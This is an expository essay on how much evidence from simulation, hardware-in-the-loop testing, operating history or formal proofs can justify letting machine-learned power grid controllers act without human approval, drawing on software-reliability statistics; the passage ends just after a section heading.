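# Can Simulation Evidence Justify Closed-Loop Authority for Learned Grid Controllers?

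## What a learned grid controller does and what closed-loop authority gives it

A learned grid controller is software that sets voltages, generator outputs or switches on an electricity network. It follows a rule, called a policy, that machine learning produced, usually through trial and error in a simulator. Closed-loop authority is permission for the controller's actions to reach grid equipment without a person approving each one. Whether to grant it depends on how often the controller would do something disastrous, which is hard to measure because a wrong action that sets off a blackout may be too rare to appear in any trial.

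### Keeping a grid within its limits

A transmission grid carries power at between 100,000 and 765,000 volts from power stations to the edge of towns, where transformers step the voltage down for local networks. Lines, generators and loads connect at substations, at points called buses. Operators have to respect three limits, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats and sags towards the ground. The voltage at each bus has to stay within a safe range. Generation also has to match load from moment to moment, and the grid's frequency indicates whether they match. When load exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz.

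Power spreads across a grid's lines according to physical laws, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. When one line trips, its flow shifts immediately to the others, which may then overload and trip too, starting a cascade. The loss of one or more grid elements is called a contingency (N-1 for one element, N-2 for two). Utilities design and run their grids to withstand any N-1 contingency and some N-2 contingencies.

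Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) names three common devices for controlling voltage. Raising a generator's voltage set point makes it produce more reactive power, which raises the voltage nearby. A switched capacitor does much the same in one fixed step. A transformer with a tap changer can change its turns ratio under load. To relieve an overloaded line, operators can redispatch generators (pay some to produce more and others less), curtail wind and solar output, or switch lines and busbars to reroute the power. Switching costs almost nothing, but there are many configurations to choose from. In the larger test grids of *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a single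 substation can have more than 65,000. The last resort is load shedding, which means cutting customers off.

Machines already do much of this unsupervised. Governors and excitation systems on generators respond to frequency and voltage, while people handle redispatch, capacitor switching and emergency load shedding. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states that operators mostly take these manual actions from decision tables, which engineers prepared by simulating the worst cases they could foresee, and that the tables therefore tend to be either too cautious or too risky for the actual conditions. Learned controllers are meant to take over these actions. Closed-loop authority is therefore not new, but a neural network's rule is spread over thousands of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot read it off a diagram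 as they can a governor's.

### One controller, from training to use

Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value, and the normal range is commonly 0.95 to 1.05. Thayer and Overbye trained a controller to keep every bus in that range on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test grid with five generators. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

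Training runs in episodes. At the start of each one, the software draws a total load between 60% and 140% of normal, distributes it randomly over the grid, picks which generators are running, gives them random voltage set points and removes one line. A simulator then calculates the voltage at each bus. These voltages are the state, the information the controller receives. The controller can set one of the five generators to one of five voltages or do nothing, which gives it 26 possible actions. The simulator applies the chosen action and recalculates the voltages. The reward is positive for voltages that moved towards the band and negative for voltages that moved away, with a small penalty for acting at all. Moving a bus from 0.93 to 0.945 is rewarded even though its voltage is still too low. An episode ends when every voltage is in band, when the simulated grid fails, or after ten actions.

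What the program learns is an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A neural network stores the estimates, since no table could list every combination of voltages. Thayer and Overbye ran 500,000 such steps for the 14-bus grid, two million for a 200-bus grid, and three million for a 500-bus grid. Learning then stops. In use, the software gives the network the current voltages and takes the action with the highest Q.

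Some designs keep learning in service, including Grid Mind, the framework of Diao and colleagues. This complicates any argument for giving them authority, because a test result describes the weights at the time of the test and is weak evidence about the controller after further learning.

Thayer and Overbye also rebuilt the Grid Mind experiment, and their results show how much a success rate depends on the test conditions. With all lines in service, the controller brought every voltage into the acceptable range in all 5,000 fresh episodes, using only two of its 3,125 available actions. Those two were enough because every episode began with voltages that were too high and the loads never pushed any voltage too low. When single-line outages were included, success fell to 83.8%, and in some failed episodes the controller repeated one useless action until time ran out.

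On Thayer and Overbye's own harder episodes, the best learned controller fixed 36.2% of the cases that began out of band. Random actions fixed 16.5%, and a simple rule (adjust the generator electrically nearest to the worst bus) fixed 40.8%, which Thayer and Overbye suspect is close to the physical maximum. Newer algorithms have done better. For *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, which runs that region's grid. Their test, also run entirely in simulation, used the operator's production model, simplified to about 1,200 buses. In each of 5,000 scenarios with ten contingencies absent from training, their controller cleared the voltage violations in a single round of control.

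### Advice and authority

Grid Mind's designers proposed that human operators verify each suggested action before anyone carried it out. In this advisory mode, the controller recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. Closed-loop authority removes the person from that decision, which matters for two reasons.

The first is speed. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) give examples of how long operators have to respond: thirty minutes for some voltage limits, five minutes for a severe frequency deviation, and no delay at all for the limits that protect a whole interconnection. Thirty minutes is enough time to read and approve a recommendation, so speed is a weak argument for closed-loop authority over routine voltage control. It is a much stronger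 argument in emergencies. Thayer and Overbye describe earlier work that trained controllers to apply a generator brake, a resistor that absorbs energy after a fault so that the machine does not fall out of step with the grid. That decision has to come within a second or so, which is too fast for a person to approve it, so the only alternative to a machine acting alone is no action.

Closed-loop authority also lets through errors that operator approval would have caught. An operator would notice a controller stuck in a loop, for example, like the one in the rebuilt Grid Mind experiment. A demand is an occasion on which the controller must act correctly, such as a line outage or a voltage excursion. If, for illustration, a controller proposes a harmful action on one demand in 1,000 and operators stop nine out of ten of these, the grid suffers one harmful action in 10,000 demands. Without approval,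 the same software causes one in 1,000.

It is unclear how many errors operators actually stop. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, so human checking is probably weakest in the events that matter most. They also say that one condition for operators to accept any new tool is that people can take manual control when it malfunctions. This protects against errors by a slow controller, but a fast one will have acted before anyone can take over.

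### Where evidence can come from

The voltage controllers described so far all trained on steady-state power flow, the simplest kind of grid simulation. The solver looks for voltages and angles at which the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. For active power at bus i the condition is

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

where V is voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines between them. A companion equation covers reactive power. The solution describes a grid that has already settled. There is no time in it, so it cannot show whether the grid would have collapsed on the way there, and Diao and colleagues state that they left such transient behaviour out.

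Dynamic simulation models change over time by solving differential equations for how generators speed up and slow down, and how their control systems respond, in the milliseconds to seconds after a disturbance. It still represents each alternating voltage by a single effective magnitude (the root-mean-square value) and ignores the shape of the wave.

Electromagnetic transient simulation computes the voltage and current waveforms themselves, in steps of tens of microseconds. This detail matters for inverter-based resources, the solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics and whose behaviour depends on their control software. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Using Electromagnetic Transient Simulation* (Prabakar, 2025) presents a laboratory test in which an inverter's current rose from about 5% to 85% of its rating in less than one cycle, around 16 milliseconds. Simulating in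 this detail is slow, and the computing time grows quickly with the size of the grid.

Engineers can validate any simulation model by comparing its predictions with measurements of the real system for a stated purpose. They can also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real device exchanges signals or power with a grid simulated in real time. Montoya, Brandl and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Laboratory Testing Methods Using Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Techniques*, distinguish two main forms. In the controller form, the physical controller receives simulated sensor readings and sends its commands back into the simulation. This can expose delays, faulty signal handling and software bugs that a pure simulation would miss, and engineers can black out the simulated grid as often as they like.

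The power form adds an amplifier, so that a real inverter or battery feeds and draws actual current. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has amplifiers of 1.08 and 7 megavolt-amperes for this purpose, described in its *Grid Simulation and Power Hardware-in-the-Loop*. Connecting the simulation to hardware introduces its own errors. Montoya and colleagues report one comparison for a solar inverter in which the average error with one interface method fell from 27.8% to 3.3% after engineers added a compensating filter. In both forms, everything beyond the device being tested is still simulated.

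Operating history is the record of a controller's behaviour on the real grid, including the demands it faced. It needs no model of the grid, and it includes faults that nobody thought to simulate. Prabakar borrows a scale of technical maturity from the space industry, whose top level is a system proven through successful missions, and adds that even technologies near the top need continued evaluation after deployment. The weakness of operating history is that quiet months add very little to it, so a controller that has run for a year and faced three serious disturbances has three relevant data points.

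A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the controller maintains a stated property for every state and disturbance within stated assumptions. For voltage control, the property might be that all voltages return to the band from any starting point in a given set, under any load in a given range. Training a controller to respect limits does not provide such a proof. Marchesini and colleagues penalised one algorithm during training for overloading lines on a 14-bus grid, and it overloaded them more severely than the versions without the penalty. A proof would rule out that outcome as long as the real grid satisfied the assumptions.

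### The claim in dispute

A severe wrong action that engineers expect less often than any trial can observe is a rare failure. No evidence will show that a controller never commits one, so a useful safety claim has to take a more modest form:

*On demands within a stated range of conditions, the chance that the controller takes a severe wrong action is below a stated figure, with stated confidence.*

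The range might be loads between 60% and 140% of normal with any one line out of service. It has to be explicit, because the perfect score in the rebuilt Grid Mind experiment held only for a range in which voltages never ran low. The figure might be one severe error in 100,000 demands, or about one a century for a controller that meets 1,000 demands a year. Confidence describes the evidence and not the controller, so 95% confidence means that results as good as those observed would turn up at most one time in twenty if the true chance of a severe error were at or above the stated figure. Five thousand clean test episodes are far too few to support a figure of one in 100,000, even if every episode perfectly matched a real demand.

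There are four competing answers to what could establish such a claim. The most permissive is that simulation is enough if engineers have validated the models and tested the controller with real hardware. A stricter answer is that only operating history counts, because unknown faults show up only on the real grid. A third is that only a formal guarantee is enough, because neither tests nor experience can cover failures this rare. The fourth is to limit the controller's authority to what the evidence already supports, for instance by allowing it only a few low-risk actions or by adding a safety shield, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

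## How much testing it takes to bound a rare failure

Suppose a controller meets n demands and handles every one correctly. Let p be its chance of a severe wrong action on each demand, the same every time, and suppose the demands are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p:

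(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller handles n demands without a severe error, engineers can be 95% confident that its severe error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate below one in 100 takes 299 error-free demands, or about thirty years of operation on a grid with ten serious disturbances a year. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free demands, while 5,000 error-free test episodes show only that the rate is below about one in 1,700.

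The same reasoning applies to operating time. If failures occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), and the upper limit on r is about 3/T. One clean year therefore cannot exclude a rate of three failures a year, because even at that rate about one year in twenty passes without any. Showing that failures occur less than once a century takes about 300 clean years.

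The arithmetic is not controversial. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The table lists 300 failure-free demands to support a failure rate of one in 100, 3,000 for one in 1,000 and 300,000 for one in 100,000. At 99% confidence, these numbers rise to 460, 4,600 and 460,000.

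A controller also has to be much better than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is one failure in 100 demands, a controller that fails on one in 200 has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail on fewer than one demand in 5,800. Engineers can allow for one failure by planning a longer trial from the start, in this case 473 demands, but they cannot extend a trial after a failure and keep the same confidence.

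### What counts as a trial

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. After one year without an error, dividing 3 by that number gives an upper limit of one error in 35,000 decisions. That limit means very little because the decisions are not independent trials. Load, weather and the lines in service hardly change from one step to the next, and a trained network with fixed weights produces the same output for the same voltages. If it was right at 14:00, it will almost certainly be right at 14:05, so the sixty decisions made in a calm afternoon are closer to one trial than to sixty.

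Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, put numbers on this with a model that has two parameters: x, the chance of failure on any one test, and λ, the chance that one failure follows another. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When x is small and λ is large, it is close to e^(−n(1−λ)x), so n correlated tests provide about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. If wrong actions came in runs averaging 100 steps (λ = 0.99), the year of 105,120 decisions would be equivalent to about 1,051 independent tests, and the limit would be about one in 350. When λ = 1, the controller either fails every test or passes every test, so a controller with a failure probability of one in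 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many were run.

Salako and Zhao also worked out what happens to an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but sees a 5% chance that they succeed or fail together. On the most pessimistic reading of that doubt, confidence in the software rises with each clean test at first, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long perfect record fits reliable software, but also fits tests that keep repeating the same easy case or a checker that misses failures, and more of the same testing cannot separate these explanations.

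Counting disturbances instead of control steps avoids much of this problem. Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Line outages in March and June meet these conditions, while three outages in one storm do not.

Daniels and Tudor think even this is too generous for most software. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed the next day. They object more generally that the probability of success is not constant, because programs carry stored values from one run to the next and the environment keeps changing. They accept the constant-probability model for something like a simple interlock with no memory. A policy network with frozen weights is close to that, since its output depends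 only on its current inputs. But the state of the grid depends on the controller's earlier actions, which leave set points and capacitors where the controller put them. Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can justify carrying the old record over. A utility that retrains its controller whenever a new wind farm connects may never accumulate much of a record.

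### The 1993 arguments

Two papers published in 1993 made the case that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), wrote from NASA about software for aircraft and similar systems, where the usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. They assumed a constant chance of failure p on each input. With K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

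1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years on one machine, about 114,000 years on ten machines and 114 years on 10,000.

Butler and Finelli then ruled out two ways around the problem. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend line to data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

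The other way to avoid so much testing was redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each action, and each fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹². But this figure holds only if the failures are independent, which has to be established. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Controllers trained in the same simulator are probably even less independent, because they inherit the same modelling mistakes.

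Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a stated belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence. They took an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the system survives a further t hours is

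R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so however long a system has run without failing, the observer can give it only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. A controller that has run for one year without failing has a one in eleven chance of running for another ten years without failing.

An observer may already know something about the system, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how much prior knowledge would be needed to supplement the test. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has survived a thousand hours of testing. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the observer must have believed before the test that this chance was 46% in one of their examples, and 49.9% in another. The thousand hours therefore added almost nothing to what the observer already believed.

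A development method's good record is weaker evidence about its next system than one might hope. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight good controllers from the same training procedure would justify 90% confidence in the ninth, but only if it is the same kind of product.

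### Where testing does work

These results concern extreme requirements, which a grid controller may not face. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers statistical testing feasible down to a failure probability of about one in 10,000, and engineers have tested a nuclear reactor's protection software this way. The method requires selecting each test case with exactly the probability that it occurs in real operation. By the rule of three, bounding the failure probability at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A grid with ten serious disturbances a year would need 3,000 years to supply them, so in practice the demands have to be artificial.

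In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, published eighteen years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they set a fixed limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, although others often reported that they had. The level that testing can support depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation it is practical to observe. They also note that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment presents the right cases and correctly recognises a failure.

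Daniels and Tudor agree that nobody can measure such low failure rates, but they argue that measuring them is unnecessary. By their account, in nearly thirty years of use of the aviation standard DO-178B and its successor, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under either standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. The record is impressive but leaves out cases where the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor themselves place the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that category, since the software did what its specification required. This exclusion matters a great deal for a learned controller, because its engineers specify a reward and a list of limits rather than the correct action in each state. Badly chosen actions then come mostly from flaws in the training objectives or coverage, and the aviation record does not count failures of that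 kind.

More recent statistical work has concentrated on the prior. Few assessors can honestly give a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate, though they may be able to say they are 90% sure it is below one in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior consistent with partial statements like this, so an assessor can accept the software without relying on any beliefs about the failure rate beyond those stated.

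This caution requires much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare it with an ordinary calculation of how many demands a system must handle without failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1, the chance of m further successes after k demands without failure is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1), and the calculation gives 4,602 demands. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the amount of belief that prior gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. Across all their versions of the problem, it was between about 39,000 and 52,000.

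An assessor with a uniform prior starts out very sceptical, giving software only a one in 10,000 chance of having a failure probability below one in 10,000. Better evidence from design and analysis would reduce the amount of testing required. But Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability, the assessor's partial beliefs must strongly influence the result, which is the difficulty Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993.

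Their treatment of failures is useful for anyone training a controller in rounds. After an error, developers could correct the software and restart the count from zero, but it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the correction achieved nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Under the conservative method, for some sets of initial beliefs, no amount of clean operation is enough after one failure.

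### What simulation changes

Simulation removes the wait for disturbances. Butler and Finelli included a calculation that favours it for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. They kept the 10⁻⁹ requirement for a ten-hour mission and assumed a tenth of a second per test. Testing would then take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 days for one with an input every month. They set systems with infrequent inputs aside as outside their subject, and warned that slower systems usually take longer to test per input as well. An emergency grid controller that acts on a handful of disturbances a year is much closer to the monthly case than to a flight computer. If a dynamic simulation of one disturbance takes a minute, 300,000 simulations take 208 days on one processor and about two days on a hundred.

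Estimating a failure probability takes more runs than bounding it, because the controller has to fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. With n runs and a small failure probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the controller fails once in a million demands. A rougher estimate needs fewer runs. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013) calculate in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed to Estimate Event Probability?* that 11 occurrences are enough to estimate a rare event's probability within a factor of two at 95% confidence, which would take around 11 million runs here.

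Engineers cannot save effort by leaving the rarest cases out of testing. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) find in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* that large blackouts in North America carry more risk than medium-sized ones, even though they are rarer.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Engineers draw dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then give each one less weight to compensate. If a scenario has real probability f(x) and the test draws it with probability q(x), each failure counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

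p ≈ (1/n) Σ [f(x)/q(x)], summed over the runs that fail

The average comes out right for any q that gives some chance to every scenario in which the controller can fail.

A controller might fail only after a certain class of double outage. If the class occurs on one demand in 10,000 and the controller mishandles one in 100 of these, its failure probability is one in a million. Drawing these outages in half of all runs makes them 5,000 times more common than in reality, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 involve a double outage and about 100 of those fail. The estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000, or one in a million, with the same 10% error that plain sampling needed 100 million runs to reach.

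The saving in test runs depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the same controller also makes a severe error on one ordinary demand in 100,000, when voltages combine in a way nobody suspected. Its true failure probability is then eleven in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs in the test have a 90% chance of missing the flaw, and if they do, the engineers report one in a million with a small error bar. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect such flaws. Software tends to fail on specific combinations of inputs that look unremarkable, so increasing an obvious stress, which works for testing a bridge, may not find them. Learned policies seem at least as prone to these failures, so a sensible test would keep a large share of plain random cases.

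Importance sampling also takes the real frequencies f(x) as given. If the double outages in the example happen on one demand in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and further runs will not correct it. Frequencies like these are hard to obtain. Dobson (2007) explains that power engineers have already designed for the failures they anticipated, so cascades consist of rare, unanticipated failures, of which a huge number are possible, each depending on those before it. For similar reasons, *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement to estimate the probability of a major power system unreliability event* (Bell et al., 2020) calls it "extremely difficult" to estimate the probability of a regional shutdown by modelling, and uses structured expert judgement instead.

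### The limit set by the simulator

Assume that all of this goes well, and that engineers know the controller's failure probability in simulation almost exactly. They still need to know about the real grid. When the controller commits a severe error on a real demand, there are two possibilities: it would have failed in a simulation of the same demand, or the simulator would have shown a safe outcome and been wrong. So

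P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator and reality disagree)

Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend estimating the chance that any modelling assumption is false and, to be safe, counting every case in which it is false as a failure.

More computing power can make the first term as small as needed. The second term, the chance that the simulator and reality disagree, has to be estimated from real events, and the rule of three applies again. If n comparisons with real events show no disagreement, and those events are a fair sample of the demands the controller will meet, the second term is at most about 3/n. With a simulated failure probability of one in a million and 300 faultless comparisons, the upper limit on the real failure probability is 1.0001%. Another 100 million simulations would change only the last digit. To support a claim of one in 100,000, engineers would need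 about 300,000 faultless comparisons, the same as the number of failure-free real demands they would need without a simulator.

Before the controller has any authority, a utility can replay recorded disturbances from past decades and check whether the simulator reproduces them. However, the recordings only show how the grid responded to operators and existing devices, and a learned controller may take the grid to states that none of them would have produced.

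Checking only whether an event ended badly is also a weak test. Nearly all disturbances end well, so a program that always printed "safe" would almost always be right. Engineers learn much more from each event by comparing whole voltage and frequency curves. Suppose that over 300 events the simulator's voltage errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 per unit, and that the controller always keeps 0.05 per unit in reserve. If the errors are normally distributed, one large enough to use up the reserve occurs about once in 3.5 million events, a rate far below 3/n.

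But the improvement depends on assuming that the errors are normally distributed, and 300 events are too few to establish the shape of the distribution that far into the tail. A protective relay missing from the model might disconnect a line in one disturbance in 1,000. The error would then be enormous, and 300 comparisons would have a 74% chance of including no such case.

Engineers can reasonably reply that their trust in circuit laws doesn't rest on 300 successful comparisons. A century of electrical engineering supports the power-flow equations, which describe a network at 140% of normal load for the same reasons as at 100%. In Bayesian terms, this is a strong prior with a scientific foundation, which Littlewood and Strigini said a very demanding claim requires. They accept that well-understood theory gives engineers in fields other than software more confidence than testing alone could.

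The reply depends on two assumptions: that the theory covers everything that determines the outcome, and that behaviour changes smoothly enough for a safety margin to be meaningful. Both are good assumptions for lines and transformers but weaker for the rest of the model, which contains relay settings, estimates of how customers' loads respond to low voltage, and inverter control software. Physical laws don't determine any of these, and a relay or an inverter can switch modes abruptly at a threshold. Grid models have been wrong about real blackouts. The learned controller is also software, so a small error in a simulated voltage may change the action it chooses.

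Known physics therefore makes part of the disagreement term negligible, and engineers need evidence for the rest, some of which they can test separately. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, 30,000 clean trials of an inverter would bound that device's contribution at one in 10,000, if the simulated faults occur in realistic proportions and the lab unit runs the same software as units in the field. But engineers cannot learn from testing one inverter how hundreds of them affect each other through the network.

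## The case that validated simulation and hardware testing are enough

People who build and install grid controls tend to give the most permissive of the four answers. They accept that every simulator has errors, but they think a validated model, a wide search for failures and tests on real hardware together justify letting a controller act alone within the conditions tested. This group includes researchers who train controllers for utilities (such as the team that used ISO New England's production model), laboratory groups working on emergency control, and engineers who already set protective equipment from computer studies.

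The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, followed much of this approach in HADREC, a project on learned emergency control that ran from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) is the project's final report. Much of the work was on load shedding after a short circuit, which pulls the voltage down. Air-conditioning motors may then stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low after the short circuit has gone. Quickly cutting off some customers lets the voltage recover, and the controller must determine where to cut and how much.

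### Staging disasters and trusting the physics

A utility cannot test a new controller by tripping lines on a live grid until the voltage collapses. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that catastrophic events are rare, but that engineers can simulate a wide variety of them for a controller to learn from. Emergency control is meant for when normal precautions have failed, so it most needs testing in the states that operators work hardest to avoid.

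Even when a test can only be run in simulation, the simulation may be a poor place to run it, because a simulated disaster contains only what somebody put into it. Supporters of simulation reply that the decision tables and relay settings in use today have the same limitation. They add that a learned controller can practise on thousands of scenarios instead of a few, and that random sampling will combine faults, loads and outages in ways nobody would have thought to write down. This is a good reply about combinations, but it doesn't help with a component missing from the simulator, because sampling can only combine what is already there.

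How much is likely to be missing? Supporters say not much, because engineers know the physics of electricity networks well. Huang and colleagues write the simulated grid as two sets of equations:

ẋ = f(x, y, d, a)

0 = g(x, y, d, a)

The variable x stands for quantities that take time to change, such as generator angles and speeds, and ẋ for their rates of change. The bus voltages are y, the disturbance is d and the controller's action is a. The function f describes how generators and their control systems behave, and g describes how the network connects generators, lines and loads. The best-established physics in the model is that of the power lines, which is part of g.

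A simulation with the right equations may still use wrong data. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that the planning model of a grid usually leaves out individual switches, while the model used in control rooms includes them. Analysis of a 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California indicated that differences between the two models can lead to conflicting results. Cassiadoro and colleagues also describe a European case in which a switch called a busbar coupler split a substation in two. Lines overloaded, and the system broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers knew of this N-1 contingency but neglected it because their study model had no switches.

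Supporters can answer that engineers should train the controller on the more detailed model and vary every uncertain number so that the controller does not depend on any one value. That would deal with the known omission and inaccurate numbers. But a model with correct physics can still be incomplete. Circuit laws would have predicted the European overloads if someone had included the coupler in the model.

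### Existing equipment and the cost of refusing

Engineers already put automatic equipment into service on the evidence of simulations and hardware tests. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that utilities widely use under-voltage load shedding. In the simplest form, a relay measures the local voltage and disconnects a fixed block of customers if the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. Engineers use simulations to choose the threshold and the delay. Commissioning tests then check that the installed relay measures, times and trips correctly, without causing a real voltage collapse. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, the limits that human operators work within also come from simulation studies, which start up to a year ahead and continue into real time.

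The obvious objection is that the relay is much simpler than a learned controller. It has one input and two settings, so an engineer can test it just above and just below the threshold and know what it will do everywhere else. The controller that HADREC trained for a synthetic model of the Texas grid took 726 voltages and 258 loads as inputs and could shed load at 258 buses (Huang, 2023, *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*). For such a controller, correct behaviour at two test points is weak evidence about the points between them. A faulty relay also disconnects only its own block, while a faulty central controller could cut customers off across the whole grid.

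Supporters reply that simple devices can still form a complicated system. Hundreds of relays interact through the grid in ways that no engineer can work out from their settings, so utilities already depend on simulation to predict the combined effect. In a simulated emergency on PacifiCorp's system, the conventional protection, which disconnects generators that fall out of step, tripped eight generators with a total output of 1,000 megawatts, while HADREC tripped one of 300 megawatts. The precedent supports simulation as a method, but a learned controller may need more of it than a relay does, and making the model more accurate is harder than adding runs.

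The remaining argument is that if learned controllers cannot meet the standard of proof, the existing system stays in service even if they would do better. Huang and colleagues describe existing emergency controls as "set-and-forget", and add that operators did not have time to understand what was happening during the 11 minutes of the 2011 blackout.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the existing scheme sheds 1,000 megawatts for an hour in each emergency and a learned controller sheds 750, while a mishandled emergency blacks out 30,000 megawatts for twelve hours. The learned controller saves customers 250 megawatt-hours in each emergency, and each extra blackout deprives them of 360,000. Customers therefore lose less energy with the learned controller if it causes fewer than one extra blackout in 1,440 emergencies. By the rule of three, about 4,300 emergencies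 handled without failure would show this, whereas a required limit of one in 100,000 would take 300,000.

This calculation treats a blackout as no worse than the same total energy lost in small amounts, which few people would accept. It also assumes the saving is correct, although engineers would have measured it in a simulator, often the one used to train the controller. Training favours actions that score well in that simulator, including some that do so only because the simulator is wrong. Nobody tuned the old relays so closely to the same software, so the comparison probably makes the learned controller look better than it is.

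Supporters can reply that a utility can keep its old scheme alongside the learned controller. PNNL built a hybrid that switches between learned and rule-based control, and tested it on the Texas model with 110 starting conditions and 20 extreme faults. Keeping the old rules helps when the learned controller does too little or detects conditions it can't handle. It helps less when the learned controller has already taken a harmful action, because a load-shedding relay can't undo the loss of a generator that should have stayed connected.

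### Building the evidence in simulation

Supporters do not rely on one large test. They build up evidence in steps, each meant to catch errors that the others miss.

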